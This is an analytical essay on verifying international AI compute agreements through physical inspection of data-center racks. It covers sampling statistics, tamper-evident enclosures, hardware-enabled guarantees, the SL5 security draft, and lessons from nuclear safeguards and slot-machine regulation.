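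Both proposals assume that rival states have agreed on what AI chips may be used for. Monitoring devices record the traffic entering and leaving a group of racks, and inspectors later check whether the traffic matches the declared work. An operator could cheat by hiding hardware that gets data past those devices. In this scheme, inspectors physically examine the racks mainly to find that hardware.

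### From a quick look to a destroyed tray

The lightest inspection is a look from outside, by eye or with instruments, while the racks keep running. The MIRI proposal suggests inspectors could do this for most groups of racks at a site. They would catch only obvious violations, such as an enclosure that no longer seals properly. Cankaya would make the inspectors' own equipment easy to check by casting its electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors would record the pattern of particles beforehand, and anyone who later cut into the resin would disturb the pattern. A part tampered with at the factory would still pass this check.

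Inspectors would open a smaller number of servers. Opening them causes downtime but exposes undeclared ordinary hardware, such as an extra storage drive that could preserve data through an agreed memory wipe. X-rays can add some detail if the inspector has a trustworthy reference.

Inspectors would take a few units to a laboratory and destroy them there, taking as much time as they need. They could choose parts that are cheap to replace but make good hiding places, and leave the accelerators alone.

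Baker and colleagues describe ways to speed up the work if inspectors do examine the chips. A laboratory with enough copies of a chip could remove a different number of layers from each copy and scan all the copies at once, rather than work through as many as 100 layers in turn. This uses up more chips and needs more equipment. The laboratory could also scan only the part that matters most, such as a security module.

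Inspectors could take some of these chips from the factory instead of a data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that a few randomly chosen finished chips match an approved design. A handful is enough to reveal a change made to a whole production run.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already combines quick and detailed checks. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, considered three instruments for checking used reactor fuel under water. Two of them image the fuel's faint glow, and the IAEA has approved both for confirming that the fuel is present. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* uses the number of checks of each kind to estimate the chance of detecting a diversion. Some checks are for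 missing items, some for items with a part removed, and some for small amounts taken from many items.

### What inspectors watch, sample and never trust

Cankaya sorts the equipment and activity at a site by how much attention each needs.

| Guards and sensors watch continuously | Inspectors check at random | The relying side never trusts, even after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch | Simple optical parts that control where data can go | Any data-processing chip or device made or assembled abroad |
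| The wiring of the monitoring devices | The sensors around the racks, which both sides test | Any software that is neither mathematically verifiable nor written at home |
| Unexpected signals from the servers | Who made each monitoring device | |
| The outer perimeter | Any tamper-evident seals | |

Opening a tray shows whether someone has added a drive, a card or a cable that could help the operator bypass the monitors. It doesn't make the tray's chips trustworthy, because the accelerators fall in the last column if a rival made them.

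The optical parts in the middle column are much easier to check. One of them, a fiber splitter, is little more than two glass fibers fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Cankaya suggests designing these parts so that a technician can replace one while the system runs, which would let inspectors take any of them to a laboratory with almost no notice. Operators would find it much harder to hand over an NVL72 compute tray on demand.

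### A metal enclosure around eight racks

The MIRI proposal would enclose a standard NVIDIA group of eight NVL72 racks, which contains 576 accelerators. Sheet metal covers at least five of the enclosure's six sides and also separates the racks. Cables, coolant pipes and air pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and doors give technicians access for maintenance. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up through the floor.

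The enclosure reduces the number of places an inspector has to check for undeclared cables, because any cable leaving the group of racks has to pass through one of a few ducts. A site with 1,000 racks would have 125 enclosures. But the walls block the view from the aisle, so an inspector would have to go inside even to count trays.

Technicians also need room to work. The proposal's cost estimate assumes 68 square meters of panels, enough for a box about 6 meters long, 3.5 meters deep and 2.5 meters high, with no metal floor. The racks are about a meter deep, so a tray could slide out at the front, though a lift tool might be a tight fit. Repairs would require opening the doors regularly. If these accelerators failed at the same rate as the older A100s and H100s, with 0.45% needing replacement each year, each group would need two or three replacements a year, plus repairs to drives, power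 supplies and cables. Someone would have to watch each repair or inspect the group afterwards.

Cankaya also suggests adding a transparent tank to the coolant line, in which the water falls through open air, so nobody could hide a cable in the pipe. Technicians remove air from a tray's coolant before connecting the tray, so the tank would probably need its own pump and a way to keep bubbles out of the cold plates. Putting the tank on the building's side of the heat exchanger might be simpler.

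Cankaya estimates that the parts for all these defenses cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group. At $4 million a rack, a group's eight racks cost $32 million, so the defenses would add about 0.1% to 0.5% to that cost. For the 1,000-rack site, the parts would cost $4.4 million to $19 million, compared with $4 billion for the racks.

The estimate leaves out guards and inspections, which Cankaya expects to cost more than the enclosure. It is also a work in progress based on three weeks of research, and Cankaya could not determine the mass-production price of the largest item, electrical filters. If many groups train one model together, extra equipment on the fast links between them could add a few percent, which would take the total above 1%.

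### How many trays to examine

Suppose the operator has altered a fraction p of the trays. A tray picked at random is unaltered with probability 1 − p. The chance that n such trays are all unaltered is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of finding at least one altered tray is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

MIRI gives this formula on the condition that every check finds a flaw if there is one. Real checks miss things. If q is the chance that an examination finds a flaw that is there, each randomly chosen tray reveals one with probability p × q, and the formula becomes

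P = 1 − (1 − pq)^n

Plant-health inspectors, who sample shipments for pests, already allow for this. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) calls q the "efficacy of detection" and warns against assuming it is 100%.

At the 1,000-rack site, 1% of the compute trays is 180 trays, which hold 720 accelerators. The table shows how many trays inspectors must examine to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

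| Chance of finding an existing flaw (q) | Trays to examine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 0.5 | 598 |
| 0.1 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 29,956, more than the site has |

The formula treats each pick as independent. Inspectors wouldn't examine the same tray twice, so they would need slightly fewer picks, about 296 instead of 299. In the last row, examining all 18,000 trays once would give only an 84% chance of finding at least one of the 180.

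The number of trays to inspect hardly depends on the size of the site. A site ten times as large would also need about 299 trays at q = 1, so a rule such as "inspect 2% of trays" would work badly. That rule would require 360 trays at a site with 1,000 racks, giving a 97% chance of detection, but only 36 trays at a site with 100 racks, where the chance would fall to about 30%.

Inspectors also have to decide how small a violation they need to catch. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses a threshold called a "significant quantity". According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, it sets the sample size by the chance of finding at least one defective item if enough are defective to add up to that threshold. AI has no agreed equivalent, and Cankaya asks readers what scale of hidden computing would matter. The answer greatly affects how many trays inspectors have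 to examine. If 18 altered trays, one rack's worth, were enough to matter, they would need to examine about 2,760, even if every check were perfect.

### What this means in working time

The service manuals give times for only a few steps, such as the roughly five minutes Lenovo allows for blowing the coolant out of a tray, so the other times here are assumptions. Suppose a technician and an inspector work together and open a tray on its rails with the coolant still inside. They might need 10 minutes to shut the tray down and unplug it, 5 to slide it out and remove the cover, 15 to photograph and compare the contents, and 10 to close and reconnect it. That makes 40 minutes, after which NVIDIA's 20-minute stress test can run unattended.

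Inspecting a tray that has to be removed from the rack and drained might take two hours: 30 minutes to shut it down and lift it out, 15 to drain it and fill it with nitrogen, 30 to examine it, and 45 to refill and reinstall it. The table assumes five teams working eight hours a day.

| Method | Time per tray | 299 trays | 3,000 trays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open on the rails | 40 minutes | 199 team-hours, 5 days | 2,000 team-hours, 50 days |
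| Remove, drain, examine and refill | 2 hours | 598 team-hours, 15 days | 6,000 team-hours, 150 days |

By comparison, a 10-minute look at the front and back of all 1,000 racks would take the same five teams about four days.

For a small p, the chance of detection depends almost entirely on n multiplied by q. The two-hour examination is therefore worth the extra time only if it is more than three times as likely to find a flaw as the 40-minute one. The best argument for many quick looks is that a weak check that takes a minute can be more useful than a strong one that takes a day, as long as the flaw is visible at all from outside.

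Lost computing time would be a smaller problem than labor. Even if each of 3,000 openings stopped a whole rack for an hour, the site would lose only three hours of its total output. The loss would be larger for a single job running across all the racks, because five teams would interrupt it about 60 times a day for 50 days. An operator would want to move the job off the affected racks before each opening, but that would reveal which racks the inspectors had chosen.

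### Clustered trays and early warning

An operator can put altered trays wherever they are least likely to be found. This doesn't matter if inspectors pick individual trays at random from the whole site, but it matters a great deal if they save time by picking a few racks and examining every tray in them.

Suppose inspectors examine all 306 trays in 17 racks. If the operator has spread the 180 altered trays over 180 racks, the inspectors have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If the operator has put them all in 10 racks, the chance falls to 16%. The International Plant Protection Convention recommends sampling in clusters when the pests are likely to be randomly distributed, but an operator who is cheating won't distribute the altered trays randomly.

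Examining one random tray in each of 299 racks gives at least a 95% chance either way. But it affects almost a third of the racks at the site, and an operator may prefer to lose 17 racks completely for a day or two.

Early warning of which trays will be sampled is a bigger threat to the inspection than clustering. If the site follows Lenovo Press's advice on spares, it has at least 360 of them, twice the number of altered trays. An operator who knew the sample in advance could put clean spares in the chosen slots, and the inspectors would find nothing however many trays they opened. The spares need to be on the list inspectors sample from, and someone has to watch the spares during the visit.

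The inspectors should select each tray only when a team is ready to open it. They need a random procedure, because people who try to choose randomly fall into habits, such as avoiding the heavy trays at the top of a rack. The operator and the inspectors could each write down a secret number, reveal the numbers at the same moment and use the sum to pick the tray. Neither the operator nor an inspector who wanted to see a particular customer's racks could then steer the choice.

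During a 50-day visit, the operator could restore altered trays in one part of the building while inspectors work in another. To prevent this, seals or cameras would have to cover all 1,000 racks from the first hour. The MIRI proposal calls for unannounced inspections and continuous guarding, which would help.

### Flaws that stay hidden and faults that look like cheating

The second formula applies q independently at each tray, so an inspector who overlooks an added part in one tray might notice it in the next. This is reasonable when the misses come from tiredness or haste, but wrong when the operator has used the same well-hidden alteration everywhere, because the inspector will then miss it every time.

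Suppose inspectors can detect one in ten of the methods an operator might use, and the operator picks one method for all 180 trays. The average q is still 0.1, but examining 3,000 trays gives at most a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. Opening more trays doesn't help, so the proposal sends a few units to a laboratory for a different kind of examination.

A capable operator would also choose its method deliberately. Cankaya points out that a state could build a replica of the inspected equipment and practice in secret until an attack worked reliably. Some alterations might also go undetected in the laboratory. Researchers have changed a chip's behavior by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon during manufacture, without adding or moving any circuits. Cankaya describes the result as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

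A larger sample also produces more false alarms. Suppose 1% of unaltered trays look wrong because of an unrecorded repair, a substitute part or a fault. In a sample of 3,000 trays, these would cause about 30 false alarms. If 1% of trays are altered and q = 0.1, inspectors would also find about three real alterations, so only about one alarm in 11 would be genuine.

The IAEA faces a similar problem. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, its inspectors compare each item's measured value with the declared one and investigate the cause of any difference above a set threshold. The paper also studies adding up the differences across the sample, which is better at revealing small falsifications in many items. Inspectors could similarly combine tray weights. If genuine trays vary by about 50 grams, weighing one tray would not reveal an extra 10-gram part, but the average of 300 trays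 would be accurate to about 3 grams. This would work only if most of the trays had the extra part and the inspectors knew the average weight of genuine trays.

Investigators still have to separate cheating from error. A reader who commented on Naci Cankaya's draft online argued that this is more than a political problem, because the false-alarm rate limits what any investigator can attribute to cheating. Inspectors could lower the rate by requiring operators to log every repair and part substitution before the visit. A tray that differed from the log would then be a violation, whatever the reason for the difference.

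### Why modest odds might be enough

Cankaya answers many of these objections by arguing that the operator has to stay hidden. A state that signs an agreement and cheats wants the benefits of both, and it loses them if inspectors find one altered tray, even if many earlier inspections missed the cheating.

The idea comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, describes parties who will cheat if they expect to get away with it. In the basic version of the protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it. A sender who tampers with one copy is caught half the time. With ten copies, the chance rises to 90%. Aumann and Lindell argue that such odds are enough in many business and political settings, and that protecting against all cheating would be much less efficient.

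Cankaya turns this into a rule that, to deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain. With q = 0.1, examining 299 trays gives a 26% chance of finding an alteration if 1% of trays are altered. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if the loss from getting caught were less than about four times the operator's expected gain. Ten such visits would raise the total chance of detection to 95%, because the operator would have to keep the alterations hidden through all ten. They would take about as much work as examining 3,000 trays at once.

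The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because, in Aumann and Lindell's definition, the protocol accuses a party only if that party cheated, whereas a strange part in a tray may have an innocent explanation. They also warn that some parties will accept the risk of being caught. A government that expected a decisive advantage from secret AI development might accept that risk, especially if it could finish before inspectors reached the right tray. Repeated visits also don't help if inspectors can't see the alteration.

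Uncertainty about what inspectors can see might deter some of these operators. The MIRI proposal would keep the exact sensitivity of some sensors secret and let inspectors take hardware to a laboratory, so the operator could never be sure what they might find. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest keeping some details of verification methods confidential, while publishing others for outside review.

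Cankaya is openly unsure whether the destructive examinations favor the inspector or the cheat, and offers only an intuition that a capable intelligence service would know what to look for. Destroying 10 racks would cost about $40 million, yet if all the altered trays were in 10 of the 1,000 racks, there would be only about a 10% chance of picking one of those racks. Destroying 10 trays from different racks would give about the same chance for a little over $2 million.

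Cankaya wants the parties to an agreement to build a prototype and have a team try to defeat it. The same trial could measure q, which nobody has published for any level of access to an AI rack. One team would hide parts in some trays, and another would examine the trays without knowing which had been altered. If the inspectors missed the parts in all 30 altered trays, they could be 95% confident that q was below about 10% for that hiding method.

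## Whether racks should be designed to be inspected

Cankaya's metal enclosure would go around racks that NVIDIA has already designed. A more ambitious idea is to build the protection into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second chip, called a guarantee processor. The paper calls the combination a flexHEG. The guarantee processor would have access to all the data going to and from the AI chip and could sign statements about the AI chip's work. For example, it could confirm that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing how the model works.

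If this worked, inspectors would have much less reason to open trays. Breaking into the enclosure would trigger a mechanism that erases the chip's secrets, including its signing key, so the chip could no longer pass attestation. The mechanism could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses throughout it. An inspector would count enclosures, collect signatures and investigate any chip that couldn't sign.

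*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the project's more technical report, also considers a simpler enclosure that only shows whether someone has opened it. Companies could probably build this version sooner, since it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, but it works only if inspectors check it in person. An enclosure that responds to tampering by itself needs sensors that keep working when the power is off. One option is to build into the walls a mesh of fine conductors whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts through it.

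Companies already sell enclosures like this for small computers that store cryptographic keys. In April 2025, four products had the highest US government security rating, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. According to *Technical Options*, a state could still probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. The existing products also have to remove far less heat than an AI accelerator produces.

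### Three ways to get the heat out

The wall of the enclosure could run between the chip and its cold plate. All the heat would then have to cross the wall, which makes the chip hotter by an amount that follows from a short formula:

temperature difference = heat × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

The table applies this to a GB300 accelerator at 1,400 watts and a Rubin accelerator at 2,300 watts. It assumes that the heat crosses 20 square centimeters and that each material has a typical conductivity.

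| Layer added between chip and cold plate | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic film, 0.1 mm | 350 K | 575 K |
| Aluminum nitride ceramic, 0.5 mm | 2 K | 3 K |
| Second layer of thermal grease, 0.05 mm | 7 K | 12 K |

Ordinary plastic film, a common base for flexible circuits, cannot be used. A ceramic plate with a conductor mesh might work, but it would also need a second layer of grease, so a Rubin chip would run about 15 K hotter. The operator would have to supply cooler water or slow the chip down. But the plates and hoses would stay outside the enclosure, where a technician could fix a leak without setting off the tamper response.

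A designer could instead put the cold plate inside the enclosure and run the coolant tubes through the wall. This would not raise the chip's temperature. For a whole compute tray, two pipes would have to carry about 9 liters of coolant a minute. An attacker might push a probe up a pipe, so *Technical Options* suggests fitting a protective layer that lets liquid through. The layer would probably also catch debris, so someone would have to clean it, and the pumps would have to push harder.

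The third arrangement has no opening for coolant. Coolant circulates in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passes its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger in the wall. A typical plate exchanger transfers perhaps 3 kilowatts per square meter for each degree of temperature difference. At that rate, a 6-kilowatt tray would need about 0.4 square meters of plate to limit the difference to 5 K. Folded into a block, the plate would take up a liter or two, which is a lot to fit into a tray about 44 millimeters high. The tray would also need its own pump.

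A closed loop makes more sense for an entire rack. A coolant distribution unit that serves one rack already keeps the rack's liquid separate from the building's, so a designer could build the unit's heat exchanger into the enclosure wall. The chips would run no hotter than they do now. However, the unit's pumps, which wear out, would be inside the enclosure.

### An enclosure that nobody should open

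*Technical Options* favors enclosures that nobody can open once they are closed, for security. That makes repair the main difficulty, especially for a large enclosure, where one failed part could affect dozens of accelerators. The suggested remedy is to include spare accelerators from the start. Spares suit an NVL72, whose accelerators all connect through central switches. They are harder to use with Google's TPUs, which connect in a grid, because traffic has to go around a failed chip.

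A sealed rack could need only a few spare accelerators. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate for A100s and H100s, a rack of 72 would lose one or two in five years. With four spares, about 97% of racks would get through those five years without running short. But drives, power supplies, pumps and hoses fail too, and a leaking hose could turn a sealed $4 million rack into scrap. It would be more practical to seal only the accelerator boards and leave the parts that break often outside.

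False alarms could also be expensive if the tamper response destroys the chips. If one tray in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, a site with 18,000 trays would lose 18 a year, worth about $4 million. A state might worry that an enemy could trigger the response on purpose. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, though a saboteur in the building still could.

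An inspector would see very little of a sealed accelerator. Under its cover would be a second enclosure, and opening that would erase the key the inspector had come to check. An X-ray might also erase it, because *Technical Options* suggests radiation sensors as a defense against sophisticated attacks. The inspector could still look for extra cards and cables outside the enclosure, but could not check for a part sealed inside.

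That examination would have to take place at the factory, before anyone closes the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues want the supply chain for enclosures and guarantee processors monitored to the satisfaction of every party. They would publish the guarantee processor's design so that each party could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The accelerator's own design would probably remain secret. A sealed enclosure would therefore give a rival government good evidence that nobody had altered the accelerator after it left the factory, but little evidence about what the factory had built.

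### Where the SL5 Standard helps an inspector

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to keep outsiders away from hardware. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing or sabotaging a company's AI models. A nonprofit task force released version 0.1 as a preliminary draft in March 2026. The standard has no legal force, but data centers built to it would be easier to inspect in some ways and harder in others.

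Its strictest hardware rules apply to the areas where a company's most valuable models run. Each accelerator there must support attestation and have an identity key from the factory. The accelerators must also authenticate each other before exchanging data, which might make it harder for a dummy tray to relay signatures from another building.

Before accepting a delivery, the company tests a sample of accelerators. It checks that the host processor can't read their protected memory, that they produce valid attestations and that they reject unsigned firmware. A treaty inspector could watch these tests or ask to repeat them on the same sample.

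An operator that followed the draft's rules on examining hardware for tampering would have access to X-ray equipment, trained staff and a collection of earlier images. An inspector couldn't rely on the operator's images, because the operator is the party under suspicion, but could use the equipment after testing it on a known object.

The network rules may be the most useful. The SL5 network has no connections to outside networks, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the areas that hold the models. These rules are meant to prevent theft, but Scher and Thiergart would limit outside traffic in much the same way for a treaty. An undeclared fiber would break the company's own rules as well as the treaty. An inspector could also examine the device that enforces the limit instead of tracing thousands of cables.

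### Where the SL5 Standard gets in the way

Admitting visitors is the smallest of the problems. Anyone without the highest clearance, including the manufacturer's technicians, needs a continuous escort, and the company logs everything they do. Two cleared people must be present at all times. Inspectors could work under these rules if they chose each tray only when they were ready to open it.

The equipment rules are stricter. The draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from the protected rooms. Read literally, the ban covers the cameras that Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to install and the radio-based seals that Staat and colleagues tested.

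The draft also makes the racks harder to see. In the areas with the most valuable models, it requires shielded enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Such an enclosure is a metal cabinet with tightly fitting doors, so an inspector couldn't count trays from the aisle unless someone opened it. The task force lists the exact level of shielding as an open question, so this rule may become less strict.

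Shielding does make racks easier to seal. An NVL72 has 27 trays to seal separately, but a cabinet with one door at the front and another at the back needs only two seals. A 1,000-rack site would then have 2,000 seals to check instead of 27,000. But any repair would break the seal on a whole rack.

Most of these conflicts arise because SL5 is meant to stop information from leaving the room, but an inspector has to take some out. As a compromise, the inspectorate could buy instruments that never leave the building. The inspector would take out only a short result, such as a list of identities and a pass or fail for each tray, after the operator had read it. The draft would still need an exception for the cameras.

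### What nuclear inspectors ask of designers

The IAEA has faced a similar problem with used reactor fuel, which is dangerous to handle and hard to measure. Its answer includes "safeguards by design", which means thinking about inspection before the building plans are final. The IAEA's 2018 guide, *International Safeguards in the Design of Facilities for Long Term Spent Fuel*, explains what this involves.

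Measurements of the plutonium or uranium in used fuel are often no more accurate than about 10%, but removing one fuel pin may take away 1% or less. Better instruments alone won't solve this problem soon. Inspectors therefore verify the fuel once, as well as they can, and then use seals and cameras to show that nobody has touched it. The IAEA calls this maintaining continuity of knowledge. Coolant measurements on a rack have the same weakness, because ordinary errors can hide a small device. A seal could therefore be more useful than a better thermometer.

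The agency classes a store as "difficult to access" when the fuel is hard to reach and any attempt to reach it is easy to detect. Operators and inspectors try to finish every necessary measurement before the fuel goes in. Afterwards, at least two independent devices monitor each possible way out, using different physical principles so that one trick can't defeat both. For a rack, a numbered seal and a camera would meet that rule, but two seals of the same kind wouldn't.

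The guide also recommends that the attachment point for a seal be part of the original structure rather than welded on later, and that it be impossible to remove without leaving marks. The door should have no hinges on the outside, and there should be a loop for the seal's wire. The guide recommends dividing a store into separately sealed sections so that one broken seal doesn't force inspectors to recheck everything. Storage racks should leave the top of each fuel assembly, with its identifying number, visible from above.

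The guide is not legally binding. It argues to designers that adding cables and openings later costs much more than planning for them. However, states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must give the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a nuclear facility. Inspectors may then visit during construction and photograph features before concrete covers them. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors see a tray design and a few finished boards before the factory attaches the cold plates.

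The comparison is weakest on repairs. Used fuel mostly moves in one direction, into storage, while trays are regularly removed for repair. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, a site with 72,000 accelerators would replace about 324 a year, or nearly one a day, in addition to other repairs. If only inspectors were allowed to replace broken seals, the inspectorate would need someone on site almost permanently.

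### What gaming regulators require of slot machines

Casinos have to repair their machines too, and they have a motive to tamper with them. Regulators address this by requiring separate compartments inside the machine. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Logic Compartment* (2006), the processor that controls a slot machine sits inside the main cabinet behind a door with a separate lock, so a technician can presumably work on the rest of the machine without reaching the processor.

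Before anyone can play, an independent laboratory certifies the machine, and the state regulator verifies its software and seals the compartment with evidence tape. Any licensed worker who notices disturbed tape must report it, and the machine stays out of use until an investigation ends.

Ontario's rules add electronic records. The *Logic Box* rules from the Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario (AGCO) require a key used only for that box and an electronic switch on access to it. The maker must also document what every communication port, switch and jumper does. The same kind of list would help an inspector looking at an AI rack, because any socket missing from it would be a violation, whatever its purpose. AGCO's standards for gaming devices also require a permanent identifier on the outside of each cabinet and automatic reports when someone opens certain doors.

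The closest model for checking software is a Missouri rule on gambling machines, *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192*. Each machine must have a communication port inside the locked cabinet that an inspector can reach without opening the logic compartment. The machine must verify its critical programs on demand, without a restart, within 20 minutes, and it must allow the use of third-party tools that the regulator has approved. The rule specifies SHA-1, an old method of computing software signatures, but requires the regulator to keep reviewing that choice. A port on an AI rack would need the same flexibility, since the rack may still be in use after its original cryptography is outdated.

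In Ontario, AGCO's *Verification of Critical Game Software* also calls for a central system to independently verify the software on each player's terminal. Self-checks must run whenever the operator or the regulator asks, and their results go into a report that nobody can alter.

Deciding which parts belong in the protected compartment can take more than one attempt. GLI (2018), a company that tests gaming machines, revised its standard to clarify which components affect the integrity of a game and to require that a backup device stay in the locked area. With AI racks, people would probably disagree about network cards and management controllers.

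Gaming rules work partly because the regulator can revoke a casino's license and the casino trusts the regulator not to steal its business. Neither is true between rival states. The checks also concern software, so they wouldn't reveal an altered chip running an approved program. Still, slot machines show that a business can operate with sealed compartments in equipment it regularly repairs.

### Six features a rack could have

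Nuclear and gaming practice suggest several features that would help with the obstacles in today's racks.

| Possible requirement | Obstacle it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing window or camera port in each tray | Metal covers hide the boards | Shows mostly cold plates; weakens radio shielding |
| Permanent serial numbers readable with the tray in place | Chip markings are under the cold plates | Forgers can copy labels |
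| Covers with built-in seal points | Inspectors can't tell whether anyone has opened a tray since the last visit | Repairs break seals |
| Removal of one tray while the rack keeps working | Pulling a tray can stop a job on all 72 accelerators | Some capacity must stay in reserve |
| Port for the inspector's equipment | Some signed statements pass through the operator's management controller | Gives attackers another way in |
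| Reference images of every tray version | Inspectors can't recognize an added part | Reveals board layouts |

Seal points look like the best value. A GB300 tray cover already has screws and latches, so the maker would only need to add metal loops that join the cover to the tray and the tray to the rack. It would be harder to keep ordinary repairs from breaking the seals. One solution, borrowed from slot machines, is to leave the storage drives and power supplies outside the sealed area. In a Vera Rubin tray, the seal could cover the processor boards, midplane and network modules while leaving the drives removable from the front.

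Serial numbers are cheap to add but prove little by themselves, because stickers can be moved, as the alleged use of a hair dryer in the Super Micro case suggests. A number engraved into the metal would be harder to move. The front of each tray could also carry a machine-readable code that links to a list of its accelerators' attestation identities. The inspector would scan the code, request signatures from the chips and check them against the list. A forger who copied the code still couldn't produce the signatures.

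A **window** would help much less. In a GB300 tray, it would save the technician from removing four screws and let the inspector look inside without breaking a seal. In a Vera Rubin tray, the inspector would see the tops of the cold plates. The IAEA's idea of keeping identifiers visible could work better here. The maker could engrave a number on the edge of each processor board and leave a small plugged hole for a camera on a flexible tube. The inspector could then confirm which board is installed, but not what is under its cold plate.

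**Single-tray removal** is already partly possible. The remaining problem is that removing a tray would interrupt a job running on every compute tray. An operator could run its largest jobs on 17 of the 18 trays and keep one in reserve, which would leave up to 5.6% of the rack's capacity unused. Less would go unused if the reserve tray ran small jobs that could stop at any time. Operators may want a reserve tray anyway to cover for accelerator failures.

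A **verifier's port** would let the inspector's laptop request signatures directly from the accelerators, so the operator's management controller couldn't withhold any. The least disruptive place may be an existing slot. *Technical Options* describes an industry standard for a plug-in module that manages a server and handles some of its security. NVL72 trays use a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections, and an inspectorate could supply its own module for that slot. Because the module isn't on the main data path, an operator could more easily feed it false readings. It would therefore be suitable for carrying signatures, which the operator can't forge, but not for measuring what work the chips are doing.

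**Reference images** would be most valuable for equipment that inspectors can't buy, such as Amazon's. The set should include photographs with the cover off and of the boards before the cold plates go on, as well as an X-ray of the finished tray. The maker would have to add new images whenever it changed a part. To protect its designs, it could deposit the images with the inspectorate and publish only a hash of each file. Anyone could later confirm that the maker hadn't replaced an image to match an altered tray.

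### Would the features pay for themselves?

*Technical Options* roughly estimates how much extra cost AI developers might accept. In ordinary circumstances, even 1% to 2%, or $40,000 to $80,000 on a $4 million rack, would be a significant burden. The limit might be 5% if regulation required the features and 20% if political leaders strongly supported them.

Cheaper inspections alone wouldn't justify spending that much. Opening 299 trays on their rails would take about 199 team-hours under the assumptions used earlier for a 1,000-rack site. At $500 an hour for a team of two, that is about $100,000 a visit. If better design halved that time, ten visits a year would save $2.5 million over five years, or $2,500 per rack. Seal loops and engraved numbers could easily cost less, but redesigned cooling or a sealed enclosure around every board would probably cost far more.

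The expensive features therefore have to be justified by what they would reveal. A set of reference images, or an agreement to photograph boards before the cold plates go on, could raise the chance of detection at every tray inspectors open without any change to the rack.

Density is a stronger objection. Requiring visible boards, or room for a heat exchanger in every tray, would spread the chips out, and the copper cables between them can't reach much farther. AMD's double-width Helios rack suggests that makers can find some extra room when it makes servicing easier. They would be less willing to do so for inspectors alone, and a country that required it might worry about falling behind one that didn't.

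Leaks are less of an obstacle to inspection than they might seem. Each time a tray slides out, its coolant connectors wear a little and might drip. Ten visits a year, with 299 trays slid out at each, would affect about one tray in six. A connector that fails under so little extra use would also cause trouble during normal repairs. Enclosures with more joints and pumps inside are a bigger risk, because a small leak could go unnoticed for longer.

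Reference images would expose more trade secrets for some companies than for others. Anyone who buys a rack from NVIDIA or Lenovo can open a tray and photograph it, so the images would reveal little to a determined competitor. Amazon and Google mostly keep their trays in their own buildings, so images of those would reveal more. A camera port in a running rack could also show what a picture of a new tray wouldn't, such as how the operator has connected its network.

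A verifier's port that reached the accelerators could also give attackers a way to steal a model, which SL5 is meant to prevent. The port should therefore carry only short requests and signed replies, and hardware should limit its speed. A locked flap sealed by both sides would show whether anyone had used the port between visits. Even then, an operator could reasonably object to a port designed by a rival government. Petrie and colleagues' approach of publishing the whole design would help, since both sides could examine it.

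Many of the features that let inspectors reach hardware, such as NVIDIA's plug-in modules and removable switch trays, exist because operators want quick repairs. But a technician replacing a failed board doesn't need to see what is under its cold plate, and NVIDIA's cold plates now cover nearly everything. Seals also slow repairs. Competition will probably keep making trays easier to remove but not easier to see into, so a customer or a government would have to ask for better visibility.

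### How long a requirement would take to matter

Features inside the chip take longest. *Technical Options* estimates that adding flexHEG hardware to all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. It could then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of the most advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if a manufacturer started work in December 2026, the transition would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. The project had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks possible only for versions added to existing hardware.

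The SL5 draft also warns buyers that security features have to be in a chip's design before tapeout, when the design goes to the factory, so they must ask for these features years ahead. It recommends writing the features into purchase contracts.

Seal loops, engraved numbers and a camera hole need changes only to metal parts, so a server maker could probably add them to the next version of a tray. Reference images could start with the racks on sale today. There is therefore little reason to wait for a complete inspectable design before asking for the easy features. Older racks would still be around for years, though, and a state that wanted to cheat could use them.

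None of the documents on AI hardware described here requires manufacturers to build inspectable racks. The SL5 draft is voluntary, and flexHEG is a research proposal. Another law or an open hardware specification may already contain such a rule, so anyone drafting a requirement should first check the Open Compute Project's rack and tray specifications. Those specifications would also be a sensible place for a new requirement, because several manufacturers already build to them. A large cloud company could act sooner by asking for seal points in its next order, and the US government could make seal points a condition of an export license.
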